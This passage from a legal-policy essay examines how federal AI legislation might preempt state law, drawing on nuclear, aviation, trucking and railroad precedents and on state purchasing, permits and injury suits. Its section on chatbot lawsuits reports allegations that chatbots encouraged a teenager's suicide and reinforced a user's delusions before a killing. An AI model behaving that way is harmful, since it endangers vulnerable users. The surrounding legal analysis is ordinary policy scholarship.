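**Purchasing.** A state may require that a model it buys for its hospitals has passed safety tests. It has less freedom to refuse purchases as a way to punish a company. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred the state from buying from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because Wisconsin was trying to deter violations rather than get better goods. The same objection could apply to a state that refused to buy even office software from developers that wouldn't let the state test their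 models for weapons risks. But Section 9 of the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let states govern their own purchases, which might protect even that rule.

**Insurance.** Suppose New York required frontier developers to carry $1 billion of insurance against a catastrophe. The law would not mention testing, but no insurer would sell such a policy without asking for test results. Utah lost a case over a similar requirement because the NRC's board had already decided how much insurance was enough. New York's position would be stronger if the federal AI regulator had never considered how much insurance developers should carry.

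**Consumer disclosure.** A state could require chatbot companies to tell customers how often their products give dangerous medical advice. This would in effect require testing, because a company has to measure that rate before it can publish it. The company could still sell a product with a high rate. A law that set a maximum rate would be much closer to California's pork law.

### Evasion or ordinary state power

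One view is that states use these methods to evade federal decisions. Congress gives a safety decision to a federal agency because it wants a single answer, and a state that dislikes the answer changes it by withholding a road or a permit. Vermont is the best evidence for this view, because its legislators learned what *Pacific Gas* allowed and changed their wording to fit.

The other view is that Congress left these powers with the states and knew they would use them. In *Pacific Gas* the Supreme Court accepted that a state could stop nuclear development altogether for economic reasons. Guarding nuclear waste costs money, and data centers affect electricity bills. Those costs are real even if a legislator is also worried about radiation or AI. On this view, a company that needs a state's land, water and customers has to persuade the state's residents.

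Both views are right about some laws. One test is whether the state would have wanted the same rule for a project with no special safety risk. Utah would be very unlikely to deny firefighters to an ordinary warehouse. But many of the towns that voted against data centers would probably object just as strongly to one that only stored photographs.

Judges may find that question harder to answer about AI, because many of the decisions are local. Vermont's legislators left hours of recordings, while a referendum decided by thousands of voters leaves almost no record except the text of the measure. A legislature that wants to disguise a safety law can also learn from Vermont's mistakes and avoid discussing safety on the record.

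### Drafting a narrower state role

The existing AI bills barely address these methods. GAAIA would displace state laws "specifically regulating" model development, so it would not reach an ordinary zoning decision. Bullock considers that phrase relatively narrow, though he objects to the clause as a whole. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers outside audits of catastrophic risk, so it might displace a permit condition that required a safety audit, but it would not displace a refusal to grant any permit.

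Congress could ban every state law that substantially affects how developers manage catastrophic risk. That would stop a state from using its electricity rules to regulate safety, as Vermont did with its energy policy. It would also give developers a basis to challenge ordinary electricity prices and water limits, by arguing that higher costs leave less money for safety work.

A more precise clause would let states approve or refuse a data center, but bar them from making a permit, a grid connection or an insurance license conditional on how a developer tests or trains its models. This would prevent agreements like Vermont's while leaving land-use law alone. However, a town could no longer accept a project in return for safety promises that the developer was willing to make, and might refuse it instead.

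Congress could also preempt state rules that single out frontier developers. This would block a noise limit that applied only to buildings where companies train frontier models, but not one that applied to all data centers. States could get around this by regulating sites above a megawatt threshold that only frontier developers reach. But banning size thresholds would be worse, since the largest sites put the most strain on the grid and states have good reason to treat them differently.

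The Telecommunications Act of 1996 offers a tested model. Local governments keep their zoning power over cell phone towers, but they may not refuse a tower because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if it meets federal limits. They must decide within a reasonable time and give any refusal in writing, supported by substantial evidence. A company that is refused has 30 days to sue, and courts must hear the case quickly. A similar rule for data centers would deal with Vermont's tactic of blocking a project through silence, and it could shorten the years of litigation. However, a town council whose real concern was radiation or AI could still give the building's appearance as its reason for refusal.

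Much would then depend on who has to prove the state's real reason. The Second Circuit put the burden on Entergy, as the party claiming preemption, while Heflin reads *Skull Valley* as suggesting that the state must produce evidence of a reason other than safety. Congress could decide who has the burden in AI cases. If states had it, fewer disguised safety laws would survive, but a small town would need lawyers and expert witnesses to defend an honest decision about its water supply.

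## What aviation law left to the states

A nuclear-style split would leave states their laws on consumers, children and workers. States have kept only some powers of this kind in aviation, where the federal government has run safety since 1958. They have kept much of their labor law, but they have lost most of their authority over how airlines treat customers and kept little control over airport noise. They lost the authority over customers because of a 1978 law about fares, not because of the safety statute.

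### How far federal safety law reaches

Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act in 1958 after several fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft that were following separate flight rules. The Act made a single agency, now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responsible for aviation safety. It has no clause overriding state safety law. It requires the FAA to set "minimum standards," and a savings clause preserves other legal remedies. Courts therefore had to infer whether the Act reserves any area of aviation safety for federal law alone, and they disagree about how large that area is.

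In *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999), the Third Circuit took the broadest view of federal authority. A flight to Puerto Rico had hit severe turbulence, injuring passengers. The first officer had seen the weather developing, switched on the seatbelt sign and warned the flight attendants, but nobody warned the passengers, and the pilot did not change course. A jury in the Virgin Islands awarded the injured passengers more than $2 million under local negligence law. The Third Circuit ruled that federal law governs the whole field of aviation safety, so a jury may award damages only if the airline broke a federal standard.

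That ruling changed less than it seems to. The judges took the federal standard from an FAA regulation that forbids operating an aircraft in "a careless or reckless manner." A jury applying that standard decides whether a pilot was careless, much as it would under state law. The judges told the trial court to restore the verdict if the original jury instructions were consistent with the federal standard.

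The Ninth Circuit followed *Abdullah* in *Montalvo v. Spirit Airlines* (2007). Passengers who had developed blood clots argued that airlines should have warned them of the risk on long flights. The court rejected the claim because the FAA regulates in detail what airlines must tell passengers. Two years later, in *Martin v. Midwest Express*, the same court let a pregnant passenger sue under state law after she fell from a plane's stairs, which had only one handrail. The FAA had almost no rules about stairs. Judge Alex Kozinski read *Montalvo* to mean that federal law displaces state standards only on subjects the FAA regulates pervasively.

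The Third Circuit also retreated when it held in *Elassaad v. Independence Air* that a passenger's fall while leaving a parked plane was outside the federal field. It retreated further in a case about engine design. David Sikkelee died in 2005 when his Cessna crashed shortly after takeoff in North Carolina, and his widow blamed the carburetor. The FAA had certified the engine's design, and the trial judge treated that certification as proof that the manufacturer had met the federal standard.

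In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), the Third Circuit limited *Abdullah* to aircraft in operation, rejecting the FAA's view that the federal field included aircraft design. The court reasoned that the design rules mostly cover how a manufacturer obtains a certificate, and that Congress had called them minimum standards. The FAA also could not identify a general federal standard of care for design that a jury could use instead of state law.

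To get a large passenger jet certified, a company might submit 300,000 drawings and complete 1,600 hours of flight tests. If certification that demanding does not displace state law on aircraft design, federal approval of a frontier model probably would not displace state law on how developers train models, unless Congress said so in the statute.

Mondaq's *The Abdullah Rule Remains Alive and Well in Trial Courts* reports that trial judges in the Third Circuit still apply *Abdullah* to airlines. Courts in Pennsylvania therefore use federal law to judge whether a pilot flew carelessly, but state law to judge whether a company designed the engine badly. This is nearly the reverse of an AI split in which the federal government regulates development and states regulate use. The comparison is limited because states influence aircraft design only through lawsuits and do not write their own design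 codes.

If the federal field of aviation safety is defined broadly, it can also displace state laws that are not about flying. In *Ventress v. Japan Airlines* (2014), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a flight engineer's claims under California's whistleblower law. He had reported that a colleague was unfit to fly, so a jury would have had to consider pilot fitness, which the FAA regulates. Vera English, the nuclear whistleblower, was allowed to sue under state law because her claim affected safety decisions only indirectly. If Congress gave the federal government exclusive authority over frontier safety and did not mention whistleblowers, a researcher who reported a dangerous model might lose the protection of state whistleblower laws.

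### Fares, frequent flyers and stranded passengers

For twenty years after the safety act, states could set fares for flights within their borders and enforce their own laws against deceptive advertising. In 1978, Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act to let competition set fares and routes. To stop states from regulating fares and routes themselves, the act barred any state law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier."

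Bullock considers this a narrow preemption clause and points out that it left most state aviation law in place, including airport zoning and rules about moving an airplane along a public highway. That is true by number of statutes, but the Supreme Court read "related to" so broadly that the clause displaced some of the laws passengers were most likely to need.

The leading case is *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). State attorneys general had agreed on guidelines for advertising fares, and Texas threatened to sue airlines that ignored them. The Court held that federal law displaces any state enforcement that has "a connection with, or reference to" airline prices, routes or services. It based this reading on cases about the 1974 employee benefits statute, which uses similar words. A state rule can be displaced even if it affects fares only indirectly or agrees with federal policy.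 Texas also relied on an older savings clause for remedies, but the Court held that a general clause could not override a specific ban. Only state laws with a "tenuous, remote, or peripheral" effect on fares would escape preemption.

Customers can still sue an airline for breaking a promise. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members of a frequent flyer program complained that the airline had devalued their existing miles by restricting when they could use them. The Supreme Court threw out their claim under Illinois's consumer fraud law but let them sue for breach of contract. It reasoned that consumer fraud law imposes the state's policy on an airline, while a contract only holds the airline to terms it chose.

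The Court limited that exception in *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014). Northwest had expelled a rabbi from its frequent flyer program, saying he complained too much, and he argued that the airline had violated the duty of good faith that Minnesota law reads into contracts. Because Minnesota does not let companies opt out of the duty, the justices unanimously treated it as a state rule and rejected the claim. An airline can therefore reduce its exposure by promising less. An AI statute with the same wording would have the same weakness, because customers could enforce only the safety promises that a chatbot company chose to make.

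During the winter of 2006–07, airlines kept passengers on grounded planes for hours, some without food or water. New York's legislature responded with a law requiring airlines to provide fresh air, lights, working toilets, food and drinking water during delays of more than three hours. The law took effect on January 1, 2008, and the Second Circuit struck down these requirements less than three months later in *Air Transport Ass'n of America v. Cuomo* (2008).

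The judges had "little difficulty" deciding that food, water and toilets are airline services. New York argued that its law protected health and met basic human needs, but a month earlier the Supreme Court had refused to create a public health exception when it struck down Maine's rules on tobacco deliveries. At least nine other states had proposed laws on long ground delays, and the judges feared a patchwork of state rules. They added that the result would be the same even if every state adopted identical rules.

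New York might have done better in the Third or Ninth Circuit. Both had read "service" to mean little more than transporting people from one place to another on a schedule, which would exclude drinks and help with luggage. The Second Circuit thought that the tobacco case had made this reading untenable. The disagreement shows the risk of using ordinary words in preemption clauses, since thirty years after Congress wrote "service," federal judges still could not agree on whether it included providing water to passengers.

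Passengers eventually got federal protection from a Transportation Department rule that took effect in April 2010. It required airlines to provide food and water after two hours and, in most cases, to let passengers off domestic flights after three. The rule was better than New York's law and applied nationwide, but for two years after the court's ruling, passengers had neither.

### Who enforces passengers' rights

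The Transportation Department can write strong rules, and under the 1978 Act it also has nearly all the power to enforce them. Morgan Lewis' *State Attorneys General Fly into Previously Federal Airspace* (2024) describes an attempt to give states some of the enforcement work. On April 16, 2024, the department signed an agreement with 18 attorneys general, according to its press release, *Secretary Buttigieg Launches Bipartisan Partnership with State Attorneys General* (2024). The partnership later grew to 22 states and territories.

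Under the agreement, a state attorney general can investigate a complaint and reach a preliminary view on whether an airline broke federal consumer rules. The state can then refer the case to the U.S. Department of Transportation, which promises to give it priority. States also get access to the department's complaint database. But according to the department, only it may prohibit unfair and deceptive practices by airlines. A state can act on its own against a ticket agent, but if the department declines to pursue an airline that is at fault, the state cannot sue in the department's place.

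In January 2026 the department's website still described the partnership as active, but by then the department had become less interested in new consumer rules. In October 2025 a group of senators objected to its plans to drop rules that would have made airlines compensate passengers for serious disruptions within the airlines' control (Office of Senator Markey (2025)). In a letter published by the National Consumers League (2025) that November, consumer groups protested the department's withdrawal of a proposal on passenger rights. A year later, in *The rest of the world is protecting air travelers*, the consumer columnist Elliott (2026) accused the department of dismantling its rules and forgiving airlines' fines.

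*DOT Abandons Passenger Rights to Serve Big Airline Lobbyists*, by the advocacy group American Economic Liberties Project, argues that federal protections matter more for airline customers than for other consumers because preemption keeps state courts, legislatures and attorneys general out. That is somewhat overstated, since *Wolens* still lets customers sue airlines for breaking their promises. But the main point holds, because a state can step in when most other industries treat customers badly and the federal government loses interest, though it cannot do so for airline passengers.

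### Meal breaks for flight attendants

States have kept more authority over airline workers. California requires employers to give a 30-minute meal break to anyone who works more than five hours, and ten minutes' rest for roughly every four hours worked. Virgin America's California-based flight attendants, who spent about a third of their working time in the state, sued because the airline did not give them these breaks.

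FAA rules generally limited a flight attendant's shift to 14 hours, followed by at least nine hours of rest, but did not require breaks during the shift. In *Bernstein v. Virgin America* (2021), the Ninth Circuit upheld flight attendants' state-law claims for breaks. It called the connection between breaks and aviation safety "far too tenuous" to bring them within the federal field. An airline could also obey both the FAA rules and the state's break requirements. The court held that the 1978 Act preempts a general labor law only if that law "binds the carrier to a particular price, route, or service," even if it raises the airline's costs.

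The federal government had supported the airline. According to McCoy, the Transportation Department and the FAA told the court that off-duty breaks would seriously burden flight scheduling and interfere with federal safety rules. The objection was serious because a flight attendant on a break may still have to respond to an emergency. If she has to be off duty, the airline may need to carry another attendant.

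In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2021), Virgin America argued that the Ninth Circuit's test for labor laws contradicted Supreme Court precedent and the rulings of other appeals courts. One such ruling was *DiFiore v. American Airlines* (2011). American had introduced a $2 charge for checking bags at the curb, and porters in Boston complained that passengers mistook it for a tip. A jury found that the airline had violated the Massachusetts law on tips. The First Circuit reversed, holding that the 1978 Act displaced the state law because that law regulated how an airline charged for a service. The Supreme Court declined to hear Virgin America's case in 2022, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

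In 2014 the Ninth Circuit held that the federal trucking statute left California's break rules in place for truck drivers. But a separate law lets the Transportation Department override state truck safety rules that it finds unnecessary or too burdensome. In 2018 the department classified the break rules as safety rules and overrode them for many drivers. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in January 2021, less than six weeks before it ruled for the flight attendants.

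The FAA is now trying to do something similar. On July 6, 2026, it proposed a rule that would override state and local break requirements for pilots and flight attendants on duty, as Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes Rule to Preempt State Meal and Rest Break Laws* (2026) explains. Industry groups support the proposal, arguing that separate state rules would make it harder to manage crews during disruptions and emergencies, according to AVweb's *Aviation Groups Urge FAA to Assert Federal Authority Over Pilot Duty*.

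Seventeen states and the District of Columbia object to the rule. In a letter to the FAA, their attorneys general argue that an agency cannot override a binding court decision on its own, and they dispute that break laws would create a burdensome patchwork (California Attorney General, 2026). The California Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Bonta Leads Defense of Flight Workers' Rights from Federal Overreach* (2026), adds that the rule would leave crews with no protected breaks during a shift. In mid-September the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* still listed the rule as a proposal.

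If the FAA adopts the rule, its view that federal law displaces these breaks will not bind the courts. In *Sikkelee*, the judges gave the agency's opinion on preemption only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. The FAA will have to show that Congress gave it power over the subject, and it has no statute as explicit as the one for trucks. An AI regulator with a statute as explicit as the trucking one could override a state labor law by treating it as a safety law. For example, it could override a limit on the hours of people who monitor a frontier model for dangerous behavior, even if Congress had never meant to affect working hours.

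### Noise and the neighbors of Burbank airport

Local noise rules affect other places, because planes that avoid one town at night have to land somewhere else or at another time. In 1970, Burbank, California, banned jets from taking off from the local airport between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The only regularly scheduled flight affected was a Sunday night service to San Diego. Lockheed, the aerospace company that owned the airport, sued the city.

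The Supreme Court struck down the curfew in *Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973) by a 5–4 vote. The majority worried that if many cities copied Burbank, airlines would crowd their flights into the remaining hours and the FAA would have less freedom to manage congestion. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, agreed that Congress had barred states from regulating aircraft in flight, but did not think it had barred a city from deciding when planes could take off.

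The majority left open what a city could do if it owned the airport. Lower courts then let public owners set reasonable noise limits that did not discriminate among airlines. They reasoned that an owner may have to compensate neighbors for noise and so needs some way to reduce it. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey kept the supersonic Concorde out of Kennedy airport. In 1977 the Second Circuit accepted that the authority could set noise limits as the owner, but it later ended the ban because the authority had taken too long to set them.

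Congress narrowed the exception in the Airport Noise and Capacity Act of 1990. Even an airport's owner now needs approval from the FAA, or consent from every affected airline, to place new limits on any jets except the oldest and loudest types. Burbank and two neighboring cities, which had bought their airport by 1990, spent years studying an overnight curfew and asked the FAA to approve it. The agency refused in 2009.

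Bullock cites airport noise as a case where gradual adjustment divided authority reasonably, though residents under Burbank's flight path might disagree. The federal government gained authority at each stage, partly because every local limit moved planes or costs elsewhere. The exception for airport owners resembles proposals to let states set safety conditions for the AI they buy. A state may be able to impose conditions as an owner or customer that it could not impose as a regulator, but Congress can later restrict that power too.

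### Why states kept truck safety

Trucking law divides authority differently, in that states lost much of their economic authority over trucks but kept much of their safety authority. When Congress deregulated trucking within states in 1994, it copied the airline clause and banned state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of a trucking company "with respect to the transportation of property." But it added that the ban would not restrict "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles."

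The Supreme Court interpreted that exception on May 14, 2026. Shawn Montgomery had lost a leg when a truck hit his parked tractor-trailer in Illinois. He sued C.H. Robinson, the broker that had arranged the truck's shipment, for hiring a trucking company with a poor federal safety rating. The broker argued that the 1994 law displaced his claim. It also pointed out that a neighboring provision, which bars states from regulating brokers' services on trips within a state, has no safety exception.

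In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let Montgomery sue. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave "with respect to" its ordinary meaning, "concerning." A rule about choosing a safe trucking company concerns trucks, so the exception protects it. She admitted that the missing exception for trips within a state was hard to explain, but thought it "better to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute."

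Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, thought the case was closer. He said the meaning of elastic phrases such as "related to" and "with respect to" depends on context. He was persuaded because federal law imposes almost no safety duties on brokers when they choose a trucking company. He doubted that Congress had used such indirect language to leave brokers in "a black hole with no meaningful safety-related regulation." A state defending an AI law could make the same argument if Congress displaced state rules on a danger that no federal rule addressed.

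### Choosing the words of an AI statute

Small differences in the wording of a preemption clause can decide whether a state law survives. Suppose a filter would satisfy the hypothetical Ohio law on chatbots and self-harm, but the developer says retraining its model would work better and cost less. Suppose also that Congress has banned state laws on the development of AI models, using one of the phrases below.

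| Phrase | Where it comes from | Likely result for Ohio's law |
|---|---|---|
| "Related to" model development | Airline statute, 1978 | At serious risk, because an indirect effect can be enough |
| "With respect to" model development | Trucking statute, 1994 | Uncertain, because the phrase depends on context |
| "Specifically regulating" model development | GAAIA, 2026 | Probably survives, though no court has interpreted the phrase |
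| Displaced once a federal rule is "covering the subject matter" | Railroad safety statute, 1970 | Survives until a federal rule deals with the same danger |

*Morales* indirectly suggests that GAAIA's phrase "specifically regulating" is much narrower than the 1978 Act's "related to." Texas had argued that the Act only stopped states from setting fares, routes and services themselves. The Court answered that if Congress had meant something so limited, it would have forbidden states to "regulate" those things. It also rejected an argument that the Act displaced only laws written specifically for airlines. The narrower reading of GAAIA's phrase supports Chilson's view that the bill would leave most chatbot laws in place. Bullock could still rely on the California pork case, in which the Court judged a sales ban by its effect on slaughterhouses.

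The railroad wording is narrower still. In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), a widow sued after a train killed her husband at a crossing in Georgia. The Supreme Court held that a federal rule "covers" a subject only if it substantially subsumes that subject, not if it merely touches on it. Federal speed limits displaced her claim that the train was going too fast, but her claim about missing warning devices survived. This standard is close to the one-to-one preemption that Bullock favors. It would also avoid the two-year gap that followed New York's loss, because a state law would remain in force until a federal rule replaced it.

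A savings clause works best when it names the laws it protects. The 1958 Act saved unspecified "remedies," which did not help Texas in *Morales*. The trucking statute named safety, and Montgomery won. An AI statute could name consumer protection, child protection and labor law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act names harms to minors but has no separate exception for adult consumers or workers. To avoid preemption, laws protecting them would have to qualify as general laws or as rules on deployment and use.

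Exempting these subjects by name could undo the preemption of state AI laws, a problem that trucking law mostly avoids. C.H. Robinson argued that a broad safety exception would leave the trucking ban with nothing to preempt. Barrett replied that many laws about prices and routes have nothing to do with safety and would remain preempted. That answer would not work as well for AI, because a law meant to prevent a pandemic also protects consumers, children and workers. If Congress saved every consumer protection law, California could reenact SB 53 as one. The clause would have to exclude the duties reserved to the federal government, such as frontier audits, and specify whether states may pass consumer laws written only for AI.

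Congress would also have to decide who enforces the federal rules that replace state ones. Under the airline partnership, a state can investigate but depends on the department to act. The food labeling law that Fu and Phillips-Robins describe lets states enforce federal rules they cannot change. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let state attorneys general sue developers over frontier safety, but it has no federal consumer rules for them to enforce. If Congress also displaced state chatbot laws, it could write a federal rule on self-harm and let Ohio sue under it. Ohio could enforce the rule even if federal officials lost interest, but could not strengthen it if it was weak.

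## Whether injured people could still sue under state law

Even if a state cannot regulate how a company manages a danger, its courts may still order the company to compensate the people it injures. A large award can change the company's behavior much as a regulation would. A law that gave the federal government sole authority over catastrophic risk from AI would therefore have to specify whether people could still sue under state law. Congress left that question open for decades in nuclear law, and judges still disagree about the answer it eventually gave.

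### The plutonium in Karen Silkwood's apartment

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel. On November 5, 1974, a routine check found plutonium on her hands, and a fuller check found it on her neck and in her hair and nostrils. Staff cleaned her, but monitors found more contamination on each of the next two days. The company then sent a squad to her apartment, which found especially high levels of contamination in the bathroom, kitchen and bedroom. Her roommate was contaminated too. Silkwood died in a car crash on November 13. She was on her way to give a reporter and a union officer documents that she believed proved safety violations at the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm to Settle Silkwood Case* (1986).

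Her father sued under Oklahoma law. Kerr-McGee admitted that the plutonium was its own but claimed that Silkwood had taken it home to embarrass the company. The jury rejected that claim, though nobody established how the plutonium got there. An NRC official testified that the company had not kept radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, which federal rules required. But the federal investigation of the incident found only one violation, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples.

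In 1979 the jury awarded $500,000 for Silkwood's injuries, $5,000 for her property and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. An appeals court upheld only the $5,000. It held that Oklahoma's workers' compensation law was the sole remedy for her injuries. It also ruled that federal law barred the punitive award, reasoning that punishing a company for bad safety practices intrudes on federal regulation as much as a state statute would.

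In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by a 5–4 vote and allowed the punitive damages. Justice White had written the *Pacific Gas* opinion less than a year before, so he had to explain why a state that may not regulate nuclear safety may punish a company for neglecting it. Congress had created no federal remedy for people injured by radiation, and White found it hard to believe that it had taken away state remedies without saying so. In its 1957 debates on nuclear insurance, Congress had also assumed that victims would sue under state law. White admitted "tension" between exclusive federal safety rules and state damages but concluded that Congress had chosen to tolerate it. Federal law would displace an award only if state and federal standards conflicted irreconcilably or the award frustrated the goals of federal law.

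Justice Blackmun, who later wrote the opinion in *English*, dissented because he would have allowed compensatory damages but not punitive ones. A company that owes only compensation can keep following the federal rules and pay for any harm that results, whereas punitive damages are meant to change its behavior. The $10 million award was 100 times the NRC's maximum fine for a single violation. Blackmun warned that a company meeting only the federal standard might face larger and larger awards until it adopted the jury's standard.

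His distinction works well as a test of purpose but less well as a test of effect, because a compensatory award of $10 billion would change a company's conduct far more than a punitive award of $10 million.

Silkwood's family never received the $10 million. An appeals court ordered a new trial on Kerr-McGee's conduct and the size of any punitive award. The company settled in 1986 for $1.38 million without admitting wrongdoing.

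### A liability cap and an insurance pool

The insurance law that White relied on is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Companies were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them. Congress capped their liability at $560 million per accident. Private insurance would cover up to $60 million of that, and the government would cover the rest.

The industry has since taken over the government's share for large reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage. Each site's owner buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, paying up to $158 million per reactor plus a possible 5 percent surcharge. The two layers total about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would have to approve any further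 compensation, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

Owners must also give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total cost of claims and litigation at about $71 million. No American accident has exhausted the first layer, so nobody knows how well the second would work.

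Supporters say the scheme guarantees victims a source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because the industry does not have to insure against its worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

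In 1988 Congress created a federal claim, the "public liability action," for injuries from nuclear material. It did so because people had sued over Three Mile Island in both state and federal courts, and there was no way to combine the cases. Federal judges can hear every public liability action, but they take the "substantive rules for decision" from the law of the state where the incident happened, unless that law is inconsistent with the section of the statute containing the insurance scheme. Congress also barred punitive damages against any defendant whose liability the government has agreed to cover, which partly reversed *Silkwood*.

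### Who decides how careful a nuclear company must be

The 1988 law left open whether state law also sets the standard of care, which is how careful a company has to be. Suppose a plant exposes a neighbor to half of the federal dose limit, and a cheap filter would have prevented nearly all of that exposure. The neighbor loses if the federal limit is the standard of care, but if state negligence law applies, a jury could decide that a careful company would have installed the filter.

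Until 2024, federal appeals courts applied the federal limits. Their main reason was that the NRC alone decides how much radiation is acceptable, and a jury that applied a different standard would be overruling it. The nuclear companies counted five appeals courts on their side. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) counts only three, because the Department thinks the Sixth and Ninth Circuits never decided the question.

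The Eighth Circuit disagreed with them in *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corporation* (2024). The sisters Nikki Mazzocchio and Angela Kraus lived for years near Coldwater Creek, outside St. Louis. They allege that the creek carried radioactive waste from uranium that a contractor had processed for the government during the Second World War. Both sisters were diagnosed with the same blood cancer in 2018. They sued companies that had handled the waste, and the companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the sisters had not adequately alleged a breach of the federal dose limits.

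Judge Morris Arnold let the case continue. The 1988 law displaces state rules only if they are inconsistent with the insurance section, and he pointed out that this section does not mention dose limits. He also cited *Silkwood* and a 1986 statement by the NRC that complying with its rules does not protect a company from liability under state law. In 1971, the same court had struck down Minnesota's limits on radioactive releases, but Arnold saw no contradiction, because Minnesota had tried to set safety rules in advance, while a lawsuit compensates people after an injury.

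The Justice Department thinks the decision is wrong because *Silkwood* settled only whether a state could award punitive damages, in a case with evidence that radiation had reached two and a half times the federal limit. In its view, state law should fill gaps in federal law, such as the deadline for suing or the way to prove causation, but should not decide how much radiation is too much. Otherwise, it says, a federal judge would have to apply a state's standard however far it departed from the federal one. This is a serious practical objection, but the statute's text goes against the department's reading. The department concedes that "substantive rules for decision" could literally include a standard of care.

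A comment in the *Columbia Law Review*, *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corp., Brooding Federal Interests, and Problems of Preemption*, defends Arnold's reading but acknowledges its drawbacks. One plaintiff could win a large sum in the Eighth Circuit while a plaintiff with an identical case in the neighboring Seventh Circuit won nothing. Jurors also know much less about radioactive waste than about cars, which Congress likewise regulates while allowing some state lawsuits.

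The companies appealed to the Supreme Court. The Justice Department advised the justices to wait, partly because the sisters also allege a breach of the federal limits, so the choice of standard might not affect who wins. On May 18, 2026, the Court declined to hear the case and gave no reasons, according to Nuclear News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination* (2026). The Eighth Circuit's rule therefore still applies in that circuit, and the other courts' rule still applies elsewhere. Arnold & Porter, a firm that defends companies in such cases, says in *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split in Place* (2026) that plaintiffs may now try the same argument in other parts of the country.

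Aviation law in the Third Circuit combines the two approaches. Under *Abdullah*, a federal standard determines whether a pilot was careless, and state law provides the damages.

That combination would be hard to copy for AI, because it needs a federal standard that a jury can apply, such as the NRC's dose limits or the FAA's general rule against careless flying. The July version of the FRONTIER Act mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework. If Congress made compliance with that framework a complete defense, developers would in effect write the standard by which juries judged them. If Congress displaced state standards of care without replacing them, no victim could win.

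### Lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known injury suits against AI companies concern suicide and violence rather than catastrophes. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had since hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling.

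The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. That December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her.

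AI companies have made two arguments that could defeat many such suits even if Congress does nothing. One is that a chatbot is a service, not a product. Product liability law can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defective design even if the manufacturer was not careless, but it generally does not cover services. Conway treated Character.AI's app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. On this view, a missing age check would be a design defect, but the content of a particular reply might not be. The distinction is hard to apply because a chatbot's design determines what it writes.

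The companies also argue that they owe no duty of care to people who use chatbots for therapy. A negligence claim requires such a duty, so this argument would matter even if a chatbot is a service. Conway thought Character.AI could owe its users a duty because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. Her opinion does not bind the California courts hearing the cases against OpenAI. The Adams estate also has a harder case than Garcia did, because its claim is for the death of someone other than the user.

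Victims of a catastrophe would face the same difficulty. If a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, the people who fell ill would probably never have used the model. The developer would blame their injuries on the terrorist's crime rather than on any carelessness by the company. Courts often accept that defense unless the crime was foreseeable. A developer would have trouble arguing that the crime was unforeseeable if it had published a framework describing exactly this danger.

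### Three ways Congress could treat the lawsuits

The White House framework would stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Suicide is not a crime, so Raine's parents could probably still sue. The Adams estate might not be able to, because her son's act was murder. States also couldn't penalize a developer whose model was used in a terrorist attack, even though such an attack could do far more harm.

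The ban's scope depends on what "penalize" means. Blackmun's dissent in *Silkwood* offers a narrow reading, under which states could not impose fines or punitive damages but victims could still recover their losses. A developer would argue that any court order to pay for someone else's crime is a penalty. Congress could settle this by specifying whether the ban covers compensation.

Senate negotiators have discussed a federal duty of care, but it is unclear from press accounts whether injured people could sue over a breach.

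Whether victims could still sue would matter more to them than the wording of the duty. If only the government could enforce the duty, a careless developer might pay a fine, but the people it hurt might get none of the money. If the bill left state lawsuits alone, victims could cite a breach of the federal duty as evidence of negligence. The senators would also have to make clear that the bill's preemption of state AI laws does not cover ordinary negligence suits.

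**Full preservation of state lawsuits.** Congress could regulate developers and leave injury suits entirely to state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes close, but it gives licensed auditors immunity. Some Democrats want to go further. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, one House member has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

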